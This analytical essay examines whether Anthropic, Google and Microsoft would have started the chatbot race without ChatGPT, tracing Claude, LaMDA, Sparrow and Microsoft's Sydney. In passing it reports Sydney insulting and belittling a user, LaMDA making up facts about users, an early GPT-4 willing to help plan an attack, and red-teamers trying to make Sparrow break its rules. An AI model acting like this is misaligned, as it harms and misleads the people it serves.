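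A more serious problem is that almost no one saw the signal in 2022. Anthropic did not announce that it had a chatbot and was holding it back, so other companies could not follow its example. OpenAI heard only a rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, which helped convince its executives that they had to hurry. If Anthropic had publicly explained its policy in September, OpenAI would have had less reason to expect an imminent launch. But it would also have known for certain that a competitor had a strong chatbot, and Altman might still have chosen to launch first.

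### Whether Claude helped to cause ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, suspects that Claude's influence went further. In a discussion of Anthropic's policy, he wrote that Claude's capabilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. His best guess was that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and found it extremely impressive. He gave this only about a 30 percent chance, but it was still his best guess because he saw many other possible explanations.

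Nobody has publicly identified such a demonstration or anyone at OpenAI who saw one, so the conjecture is unproven. It also fits poorly with John Schulman's account, in which ChatGPT grew out of his earlier question-answering work. Anthropic trained Claude in the spring of 2022 at the earliest, so OpenAI probably didn't get the idea of a chat assistant from it.

The conjecture is much more plausible in a weaker form, in which Claude had little to do with how OpenAI built ChatGPT but a good deal to do with when OpenAI released it. The four people quoted in the Reuters investigation attribute OpenAI's sudden rush in November to rumours about Anthropic. They do not mention a demonstration, but rumours would have been enough to prompt the rush.

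In Ned Hall's example, Billy would have thrown his rock whether or not Suzy threw hers. OpenAI, in Suzy's position, released ChatGPT when it did partly because it had heard that Anthropic was about to release Claude. Claude was therefore one of the causes of ChatGPT's release, and we cannot count the two chatbots as separate routes to the same race. They still show that two companies could build the technology, but not that both were independently about to release it, because Anthropic had decided against a release and OpenAI's timing depended on a false belief about Anthropic's plans.

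### How much time the restraint bought

Amodei said in February 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months" from Anthropic's decision. This is about right if Anthropic would otherwise have launched Claude as soon as it was ready. By Perrigo's date, Claude was ready around the start of September 2022, so a successful launch would have started the race about three months earlier. By Anthropic's spring date, the gain could have been six months or more, though the first version may not have been fit for the public.

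If Anthropic had never built Claude, there would have been no rumour in mid-November, and OpenAI would probably have released its chatbot one to four months later than it did. Compared with that scenario, Anthropic brought the race forward by about as much as withholding Claude had delayed it. Keeping Claude private served Anthropic's purpose better than releasing it would have, but building it still did some harm. Both estimates are rough, and the figure of one to four months also depends on anonymous sources being right about the rumour.

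The estimate also assumes that a launch by Anthropic would have had the same effect as ChatGPT's. Anthropic was far less well known than OpenAI, and its later practice suggests it might have offered Claude to programmers and businesses before the general public. Mann gave the example of a later version of Claude that could operate a computer. Anthropic built a prototype for consumers, decided it wasn't safe enough, and released the feature only to developers, through its API. A launch like that in September 2022 might have alarmed competitors without causing a public craze, in which case holding Claude back delayed the race by less than three months.

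It is also unclear how much the extra time helped. Anthropic used it for testing and research. Other companies did not know they had a few more months, so they had no particular reason to use them for safety work. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had made the right choice, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

### How long Anthropic would have waited

If ChatGPT had never appeared, Anthropic's policy set no date for releasing Claude. More testing would not have removed Amodei's fear of starting a race, but another company's launch did. Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic had waited, someone else had released a chatbot, and Anthropic could release its own once the arms race had begun. Anthropic was like Billy in Hall's example if he had decided to throw only after Suzy did, so it could not have served as a backup cause of the race.

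Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic moved fairly quickly. Singh writes that by the time Anthropic formally introduced Claude in March 2023, several partners had already spent months testing it, including the search engine DuckDuckGo, the question-and-answer site Quora, and Notion, which makes software for organising work. Some supporters were uneasy even then. In an online discussion titled *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, one commenter had heard from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front in AI but not lead, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter objected that Claude seemed to be ahead of the public competition when it came out.

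Anthropic might have released Claude to attract investment even if no competitor had launched first. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, most of it from FTX. The exchange collapsed in November, nineteen days before ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic could no longer raise money from its largest backer. A reader in another discussion, *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, recalled that limited access to Claude began about two months after the bankruptcy and about a month before Google invested. This order of events suggests that Anthropic needed something to show investors, but ChatGPT's release would explain the timing equally well.

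Anthropic would soon have needed more money. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3, which came out in March 2024, cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that leading models begun in 2024 would cost about $1 billion. The 2022 funding might have paid for a model or two at the lower prices, but not for the next generation. A public launch was not strictly necessary to raise money, since FTX had invested before Anthropic had any product on the market, but few investors are likely to put billions into research on a chatbot that is not for sale. Mann has since said that without a business the company would lack the money and influence its safety work requires.

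Anthropic's later record also suggests that it will hold back for a while but is reluctant to do so indefinitely while others go ahead. In March 2023 it announced plans to develop models beyond certain levels of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and it later adopted this as policy. It removed the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It replaced the commitment with non-binding safety goals, regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and recommendations for the whole industry. In a passage quoted by Futurism, Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do safety research.

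Futurism found some truth in this argument but called it a spurious reason to stop leading by example, and pointed out that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was harsher. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself and had always paid too little attention to the harm that existing chatbots do. Some critics who share Anthropic's worries about AI go further and argue that its founders have sped up the technology from the start and used unsound safety arguments to justify it.

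Anthropic has delayed models in other cases. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company limited it to selected partners, who could use it to repair their systems first (University of Maryland, *The Deferral Trap*). Amodei later cited this decision in defending the company's record, and *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) puts the delay at four months. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. These delays lasted only months. After reading the company's filing for its public share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would not slow down much unless the whole industry did.

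This record is an imperfect guide to 2022, when Anthropic was a small company hoping to prevent a race, because by 2026 it was a huge company in a race that already existed. Holding back made more sense in 2022, when a race might still have been prevented. Anthropic's reasoning is still consistent, since it has been most willing to wait when it thought waiting would make a difference.

If OpenAI had released a chatbot with GPT-4 in early 2023, as it apparently planned, Anthropic would probably have followed within a few months, much as it did in reality. If no competitor had released one, the cost of training would probably have pushed Anthropic into selling Claude in 2023 or 2024. Its first customers would most likely have been businesses like Notion, whose users would have used Claude as a feature of a product they already had.

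## Google's chatbots and its response to ChatGPT

Google was in a much stronger position than Anthropic. It had its own AI chips, a search engine that billions of people used, and several of the researchers who invented the Transformer, the network design behind both GPT-3 and Claude. By 2020 it also had a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. Some of its developers wanted the public to try it, but Google's managers kept turning them down until OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

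### Meena and LaMDA

The fullest account of these years is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. According to the article, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started building a chatbot as a side project around 2018. He wanted to imitate human conversation more closely than anyone had before. He and his colleagues called the program Meena and kept it private until January 2020, when *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described how it worked.

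Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. It had no hand-written rules for dialogue. Given up to seven earlier messages, the network generated 20 possible replies and sent the one to which it assigned the highest probability. The researchers highlighted one exchange in which Meena wrote that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences" and that horses go to "Hayvard".

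Judges rated each reply on whether it made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would suit many other remarks. The second criterion was needed because a program could score well on the first with generic replies. One that answered every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok" scored 70 percent for making sense. The final score was the average of the two percentages. Meena scored 79 percent, humans 86 percent, and Mitsuku, an older chatbot that had won several prizes, 56 percent.

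Facebook researchers objected in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) that Google employees had held the conversations and knew which program they were talking to, since some of them typed "Hi Meena!" Adiwardana and colleagues did use outside workers to mark the replies, but nobody else could repeat the test because Google had released neither the model nor the exact wording of the questions. Their more useful finding was that versions of Meena that predicted text better also scored higher with the judges. This suggested that Google could improve the chatbot simply by making the network larger and training it on more text.

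Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Google showed it at its annual conference in May 2021, in recorded conversations where it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. The paper *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described the model the following January. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena and not far short of GPT-3, and was trained on 1.56 trillion words.

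The team then trained LaMDA further in two stages. First, paid workers chatted with it, and others rated its replies for sense, specificity, interest and safety. LaMDA learned to predict those ratings. It then generated several replies at a time, discarded any it predicted raters would call unsafe, and sent the one with the highest predicted ratings, with sense counting three times as much as specificity or interest.

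In the second stage, LaMDA learned to check its drafts with a search engine, a calculator and a translator. When a researcher asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA drafted a reply saying that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is hardly possible, because Miró was active until the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for both names, found no support for the claim, and instead mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to a gallery's website.

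After this training, 92.3 percent of LaMDA's replies made sense. Known sources supported 73.2 percent of the replies that made claims about the outside world. This was a good result for a language model in 2022, but it was worrying for Google because its main business was answering questions.

### How they differed from ChatGPT

Meena would have been nearly useless for office work. It could read at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 85 words, and write at most the same amount, so it could not have summarised a report or drafted a long letter.

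LaMDA was much more capable, but Google had trained and tested it mainly as a conversation partner. None of the ratings measured whether it could rewrite a paragraph or fix a computer program on request. In the closest thing to a test of usefulness, LaMDA played Mount Everest, teaching facts about itself, and a music adviser. Raters found 65 percent of its messages helpful as Mount Everest and 57 percent as the music adviser, compared with 18 and 31 percent for the same model without the extra training. Thoppilan and colleagues also reported that LaMDA sometimes promised repeatedly to answer a question later, tried to end the conversation early, or made up facts about the user. They described their work as a recipe for making versions of LaMDA for particular applications, though not the final recipe.

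OpenAI, by contrast, had been training its models to carry out written requests since InstructGPT. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reported that people who tried ChatGPT in its first week had it write computer code and parody Bible verses. This range made the program seem useful as well as clever. Google had an equally large language model and an entertaining chatbot, but it would still have had to turn them into an assistant, so the common claim that it had ChatGPT two years before OpenAI is too strong. However, the work would probably have taken only months once managers had decided to do it, because LaMDA started out as a general language model and the training methods were public.

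### DeepMind's Sparrow

DeepMind, another part of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had come closer to OpenAI's method. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, but it still worked separately from Google's own AI researchers. In September 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). LaMDA had learned only from examples and rankings, without reinforcement learning.

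DeepMind built Sparrow from Chinchilla, its language model with 70 billion parameters. It wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, including rules against offering financial advice and claiming to have feelings or religious beliefs. Some participants chose the best of several replies, and DeepMind used their choices to train reward models like ChatGPT's. Others tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a single rule they had been given, and DeepMind used those conversations to train another model to estimate whether a reply broke a given rule. It then trained Sparrow to score well on both kinds of model. Sparrow could also search Google and display the passage it had relied on beside its answer.

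When Sparrow offered evidence for a factual answer, participants judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78 percent of the time. They got it to break a rule in 8 percent of attempts, about a third as often as with the original model. But the training did not make Sparrow better at avoiding stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that this was partly because Sparrow could usually find a web page that seemed to justify such answers, and partly because, to protect participants, they had collected less data on distressing subjects.

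Two months before ChatGPT's release, Alphabet had Sparrow, a chatbot made in much the same way and with a feature that ChatGPT lacked. Alphabet had no plans to sell it. DeepMind's announcement, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), called Sparrow a "research model and proof of concept". Geoffrey Irving, who led the work, told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not released it because it had many biases and other flaws. He said "We're not close to there" about whether it might become a general assistant or a tool for particular industries.

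In January 2023, TIME reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow, a trial for invited users, some time that year. DeepMind wanted to work on features such as citing sources first, TIME said, although the September version could already show its evidence. If Hassabis had this plan before ChatGPT appeared, it is some of the best evidence that part of Alphabet was moving towards a release on its own, though a trial for invited users would not have caused a public craze. The date of the plan is uncertain. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) places Perrigo's interview with Hassabis in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's launch, but the January article compares Sparrow with ChatGPT, so some of it must have been written afterwards.

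DeepMind was less secretive about its methods than about its products. Early in 2022 it published the research behind Chinchilla, which showed how to train a more capable model with the same computing power. Its ethics board discussed whether publishing it would help less careful companies. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind went ahead partly because "we weren't the only people to know" about the finding. The knowledge needed to build a good chatbot was spreading whether or not Google released one.

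### Why Google kept its chatbots private

After the Meena paper came out in 2020, its team asked for a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, an earlier language model. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until that year, told the Wall Street Journal that Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Pichai had announced those standards in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract. They require Google to test its AI for safety and to avoid reinforcing unfair bias. A language model trained on social media will always have some trouble meeting the second requirement, so managers could cite it to refuse a release for as long as they wanted.

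De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, the voice program on phones and home speakers, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives stopped short of a public demonstration. When the two researchers prepared to leave, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA. According to Fox Business, he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character. This episode is unusually good evidence of what Google wanted before ChatGPT, because Pichai preferred to lose Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, rather than commit to a launch.

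Google came closer to a release in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, says the company considered launching a version at its May conference but dropped the idea when his views began to cause controversy internally. Google later fired him, and no other published source supports his account, so it deserves some caution. In August the company let the public try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which offered three structured demonstrations rather than an open text box. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) noted that these were much more limited than ChatGPT.

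One of Google's fears was embarrassment. Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler, and Google's language research had led to a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, an ethics researcher who said the company had fired her over a paper about the risks of language models. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that these episodes had made executives wary of the harm a public chatbot could do to Google's reputation and to search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A chatbot that answers in a paragraph also gives people less reason to visit other websites, and Google had long been in disputes with publishers over traffic.

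Google's own explanation, given by a spokesman, was that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day. Pichai later told Bloomberg that when people ask Google how much Tylenol to give a three-year-old, "There's no room to get that wrong" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

The claim that Google held LaMDA back to protect its advertising comes mostly from unnamed employees, and no published document shows it. By contrast, Google has openly stated its concerns about accuracy and safety, and the LaMDA and Sparrow papers show that these problems were real. But the two motives are hard to separate because Google's revenue depends on people trusting its answers. A false answer about medicine, for example, could both harm the user and damage the business.

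### The staff meeting in December 2022

About two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google employees asked their executives at a company-wide meeting whether Google had missed its chance. CNBC obtained an account of the meeting, on which the other reports rely. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, defended waiting. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, they said a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk". According to Gizmodo's summary, they worried that a chatbot's mistakes would make people trust Google's other products less, whereas small start-ups had little to lose.

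Dean accepted that conversation "really strikes a need that people seem to have", but complained that such models invent things, and joked that one might tell you elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. He said Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products". Pichai told the staff that 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for AI in conversation and search.

These statements don't settle what Google would have done without ChatGPT, because the executives were already reacting to it and had anxious staff to reassure. Still, if Google had been a few weeks from launching its own open chatbot, this would have been a natural time to tell employees. Dean and Pichai instead described a general intention to use language models more visibly, which could have meant better search results and a more talkative Assistant.

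### Why a leading company may wait

Google's caution can make business sense even if its chatbot was good. A start-up gains whatever a new product earns, but an established company also loses some existing sales as customers switch from its old product to the new one. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it means a company may have less reason to launch first if it has more existing sales to lose.

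A rival's launch changes Google's calculation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Google's search business is worth 100, and that a popular chatbot would reduce this by 15 because people would ask it questions instead of running searches that show advertisements. If Google launched the first chatbot, the product would be worth 10, but the damage to Google's reputation would be 5. Now suppose a rival launches first, so Google loses the 15 whatever it does. Google's own chatbot would then be worth only 6, because it would share the market, but the damage to its reputation would fall to 3, because people would have learned to expect mistakes from chatbots.

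| | Google waits | Google launches |
|---|---|---|
| No rival chatbot | 100 | 100 − 15 − 5 + 10 = 90 |
| A popular rival chatbot | 100 − 15 = 85 | 85 − 3 + 6 = 88 |

Google does better to wait until a rival launches a chatbot, and then launch its own. In general, going first is worthwhile only if the chatbot earns more than Google loses from reduced search business and a damaged reputation combined. After a rival's launch, Google loses the search business either way, so its chatbot only has to earn more than Google loses from the damage to its reputation.

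With these numbers, waiting can be the better choice for Google even if it expects OpenAI to launch. Going first gives Google 90. If it waits, it ends up with 100 if no rival launches and 88 if it has to follow one, so waiting is better unless the chance of a rival's launch exceeds five in six. This depends on Google's being able to catch up. If coming second would leave it with 75 instead of 88, waiting would be a mistake once a rival's launch was more than 40 percent likely. Pichai evidently thought that Google could catch up. In an email to staff in February 2023, he pointed out that some of its most successful products had not been first to market.

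Google's managers may never have reasoned in quite this way, but the comparison explains how they could refuse to release LaMDA for years and then release something similar within months of ChatGPT's launch, even though the technology hadn't changed much.

### The code red and Bard

While asking employees for patience, Pichai also reorganised their work. The New York Times reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai told several groups to concentrate on AI prototypes and products, according to Business Chief's *What Does Google CEO Sundar Pichai Really Think of OpenAI?*. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* adds that the company asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, although they had stepped back from running it.

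Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. A sample Bard answer in Google's promotional material wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had taken such a picture in 2004. The mistake became widely known on 8 February, while Google was holding a presentation in Paris, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion that day.

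This was the kind of embarrassment that executives had been warning about, and the hurry had made it more likely. Employees were unhappy as well. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that staff asked Pichai about Bard, and that the head of the project told them it was a "collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". Keeping Bard separate from search was a sensible way to limit the damage, because people doubt search results less when an experimental chatbot gives a wrong answer than when search itself does. But Google could have released a chatbot under another name in 2020 or 2021, so fear for the reputation of search was never a complete obstacle.

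Bard opened to the public on 21 March, through a waiting list in the United States and Britain. In June it was still an experiment on a test website, and Pichai told Bloomberg it was "very early" days. Like every other chatbot, Bard still produced false statements, and Google had not solved its quality problem in the four months since ChatGPT's launch. Google told the Wall Street Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. This is Google's clearest statement that ChatGPT lowered the standard a chatbot had to meet.

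In April, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the research group where Shazeer had worked, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. The two laboratories had been building separate language models and competing for computing power. Sparrow never became a public product, and the combined laboratory began work on Gemini, the model family after which Bard was later renamed. The merger is another sign that Google was not ready for a race in 2022, since a company preparing for one would have had good reason to combine its researchers earlier.

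### What Pichai and Hassabis have said since

Pichai has argued for years that Google was close to releasing its own chatbot. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in 2025, he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV and City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. He credited OpenAI with going first, and said that Google's chatbot still had a lot of issues and that people would not have been "okay with Google putting out that product".

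Pichai returned to the subject in April 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint. The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch* quotes him as calling the program that Lemoine spoke to "an early version of ChatGPT". He said that in another universe, Google probably shipped it "nine months later or something". The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) interpreted his remarks as rejecting the idea that Google had missed the first wave of chatbots. In the same interview, he called the story that Google invented the Transformer and failed to use it "a bit misunderstood", because, as PPC Land reports, Google had used it early on in its search engine.

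It isn't clear when the nine months start. If he meant from ChatGPT's launch, Google would have released a chatbot in about August 2023, noticeably later than "a few months" suggests. If he meant from the Lemoine affair, which became public in June 2022, he was describing a launch in about March 2023, when Google released Bard.

The second reading fits his earlier remark better, but it makes both remarks hard to believe. Google took almost four months after ChatGPT's launch to release Bard, even with a code red in force and several teams taken off other work. Pichai suggests that Google would have been about as fast without any of that. He also has an obvious interest in this version of events, since investors have often asked whether he let a small company overtake Google with Google's own invention. Saying that Google was nearly ready and chose to be careful is about the best answer he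 could give. His comment that people would not have accepted the product from Google is more believable, because it agrees with what he told employees in December 2022 and doesn't help his claim that a launch was near.

In *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (Axios, 2024), Hassabis said he would have preferred AI to stay at "more of a scientific level", but that it had become too popular for that. A reposted news item, *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022*, reports his later interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram. He told her that every major laboratory had equivalent systems in 2022 and that OpenAI was simply the first to release one. He said the release set off a "ferocious commercial pressure race" for which even OpenAI was unprepared. He had wanted to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and use it for scientific problems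 such as curing cancer.

Hassabis too has reasons to tell the story this way, since he now runs one of the main competitors in the race and it is more comfortable to say he was forced into it. In his case, though, there is supporting evidence from the time. When Perrigo interviewed him in November 2022, he was already telling competitors not to "move fast and break things", and he compared some of them to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. His claim that everyone had equivalent systems is less reliable. It is roughly true of the underlying language models and, in Sparrow's case, of the training method, but neither LaMDA nor Sparrow was a general assistant ready for millions of people to use.

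Pichai and Hassabis could both be right about their own parts of the company. Until the merger, Google could have been preparing a product based on LaMDA while DeepMind was in no hurry with Sparrow. But if they are describing the whole company, their accounts conflict, and Hassabis's better fits the record from before November 2022.

### Whether Google would have started the race

Google would eventually have used its language models in public products. It had been running internal demonstrations of search with LaMDA-like answers since early 2022, AI Test Kitchen was already open, and Dean said he wanted the models to be more visible. If no competitor had launched, Google would probably have added written answers to search and improved Assistant during 2023 and 2024, one feature at a time. It was less likely to release a free chatbot that would attempt any task. It had refused several proposals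 for something like that over nearly three years, and I doubt its reasons would have disappeared by themselves, since its chatbots were still inventing facts when it finally agreed to release one. I would guess that, without outside pressure, the chance of Google launching such a chatbot by the end of 2023 was about one in three.

Google did little to make a first launch inevitable, but it made a race very likely once someone else had launched. It declared a code red within weeks of ChatGPT's release and announced a competitor less than ten weeks after it. Google would very likely have done the same if OpenAI had waited and released its chatbot with GPT-4 in early 2023, because the threat to search would have been at least as great.

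Even this depended on what kind of product came first. ChatGPT alarmed Google because millions of people were asking it questions they might otherwise have typed into a search engine. Anthropic might well have started by selling a chatbot only to businesses, which would have drawn few questions away from search at first. Google could then have kept waiting, perhaps for another year or more.

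## Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the planned release of GPT-4

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Microsoft was already preparing a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. The chatbot would run on GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training but not yet released. Microsoft was also negotiating another large investment in OpenAI. A chatbot inside a search engine was the kind of product most likely to alarm Google. Work on Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 would have continued if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, so they are the best candidates for what would have started the race instead.

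### Microsoft's Sydney chatbots

Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after releasing it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in 2023 that the company then had to solve the problems behind Tay's behaviour to avoid repeating the mistake (Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*). From 2017, Microsoft built a series of more modest bots. MobileSyrup, summarising an investigation by The Verge, reports that these bots used machine reading comprehension, in which a program looks for the answer to a question in a given passage, and that they were less capable than OpenAI's models.

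Microsoft later moved to a single bot, code-named Sydney. A spokeswoman said the company began testing it in India in late 2020, while The Verge reported that the first public tests inside Bing took place in 2021, in a few countries. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, quoted Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Microsoft's web services, as writing that Sydney had run "in several markets for a year with no one complaining". Microsoft therefore had a chatbot in limited public use at least a year before ChatGPT, but showed no sign of wanting to offer it more widely. People who knew the early versions told The Verge that those versions had much less personality than the one that later became famous.

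In the summer of 2022, OpenAI showed Microsoft a model more advanced than GPT-3.5. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, called it "game changing", according to *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. He wrote that the model inspired his team to explore how to build it into Bing. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the demonstration took place in early summer. OpenAI did not finish training GPT-4 until August, so if he was right, Microsoft saw an unfinished version.

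Ribas's team then built a system called Prometheus. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* describes it as a combination of OpenAI's next-generation model and Bing. A language model alone can draw only on its training text, which for the first ChatGPT ended in 2021. Prometheus turned a user's message into search queries, ran them in Bing, and gave the results to the model, which used them to write its answer. The chatbot could therefore discuss that week's news, which ChatGPT could not. Google's LaMDA had similarly used a search engine to check its drafts.

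### The complaint of 23 November

A week before ChatGPT's launch, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about Bing's new chat feature. The chatbot had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and added "You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply, in which the chatbot wrote "I am perfect and superior." A second user wanted Microsoft to fix the bot or remove it. The company's representative on the forum asked whether the post was about Bing.

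Mollman could not confirm that the quoted replies were genuine, and Microsoft has since taken the forum down, though an archived copy survives. But the replies closely resemble what American users saw in February 2023, and a hoaxer in November could not have known how the chatbot would behave three months later. Microsoft also confirmed that it had tested Sydney in India and that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Parakhin first insisted that there had been no such feedback, then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

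It is less clear which model Gupta was using, but it was probably GPT-4. Microsoft said only that Sydney used "earlier models", which could mean any model since 2020. But a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, describes a test of GPT-4 in India that Microsoft ran without approval from the safety committee it shared with OpenAI. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up that committee's procedures in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release, and the committee did review GPT-4. The Verge's sources also said that Sydney acquired more of its personality only in late 2022.

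Whichever model it was, Microsoft cannot have started this trial in response to ChatGPT, which did not yet exist as a product. This evidence is stronger than any available for Google or Anthropic, because members of the public were already using Microsoft's chatbot and complaining about it in writing. But Microsoft had tested Sydney for about two years without releasing it worldwide, and the complaint alone would be consistent with another two years of tests. The new model and the work on Prometheus are the reasons to think that this trial was leading to a launch.

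### The schedule for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after it finished training. It spent much of that time testing the model and training it to refuse dangerous requests. Specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks tried early versions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). One outside tester later recalled that the first version he used would help plan a terrorist attack without objecting, and that a supposedly safer version was almost the same. He was worried enough to approach an OpenAI board member. In late January 2023, Kahn wrote that GPT-4 was still in testing and OpenAI might release it very soon.

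The public had been using GPT-4 since 7 February, when Microsoft launched the new Bing. Microsoft said at the time only that the model was more advanced than GPT-3.5, and Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* suggested that it might be GPT-4. Microsoft confirmed that it was on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, five weeks after the Bing launch.

OpenAI's plans before ChatGPT are harder to establish. Accounts of a plan to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with chatbots that would let people try it, all rely on memory, and they differ on the month.

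The evidence that OpenAI would have released GPT-4 doesn't depend on those memories. OpenAI had paid for the training, had outsiders testing the model, and had given it to its largest investor to build a product on. It was going to sell GPT-4 in some form, but it might not have released a chatbot. It had sold GPT-3 to programmers through its API, and its executives had twice changed their minds about chat in autumn 2022. OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 to programmers first too, and most people would then have first used it in Bing.

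### Whether ChatGPT brought the launches forward

There is no evidence that ChatGPT's success made OpenAI release GPT-4 earlier. GPT-4 came out in March, the month that Reuters's sources remembered as the original plan and two months later than the one Altman remembered. ChatGPT could have delayed GPT-4, because the two needed the same chips. In early 2023, Altman texted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that ChatGPT had reached its capacity of 6 million users a day and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who wanted to sign up. The news site GeekWire found the exchange among more than 200 documents, many of them made public in Musk's lawsuit. A company this short of computing power would have struggled to introduce a larger model. But this explanation is supposition too, since the safety tests could have taken longer than OpenAI expected.

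The evidence that ChatGPT hurried Microsoft is stronger. On 6 January 2023, Fortune (2023) relayed a report that Bing's chatbot might launch before the end of March and that Microsoft was still examining its accuracy. Microsoft presented the chatbot on 7 February to nearly 100 journalists and analysts at its headquarters (Oreskovic, 2023). The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding GPT-4 to Bing too quickly, because the chatbot still gave inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead, according to Business Today (2023). It apparently did so partly because people at Microsoft resented ChatGPT for drawing attention away from the company.

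If people at Microsoft resented being upstaged, they presumably already had a launch of their own in mind. Their resentment is therefore evidence that ChatGPT made Microsoft hurry and that Microsoft would have launched a chatbot even without ChatGPT.

No published document gives the launch date Microsoft had in mind in October or November, so it is unknown how much time the hurry saved. The launch on 7 February came before the end-of-March target reported five weeks after ChatGPT's release, but Microsoft may already have brought its plans forward by the time of that report. Microsoft had seen the model in the summer and had a version in public trials by November, so a launch between March and the summer of 2023 looks likely even without ChatGPT. The hurry probably saved between one and five months.

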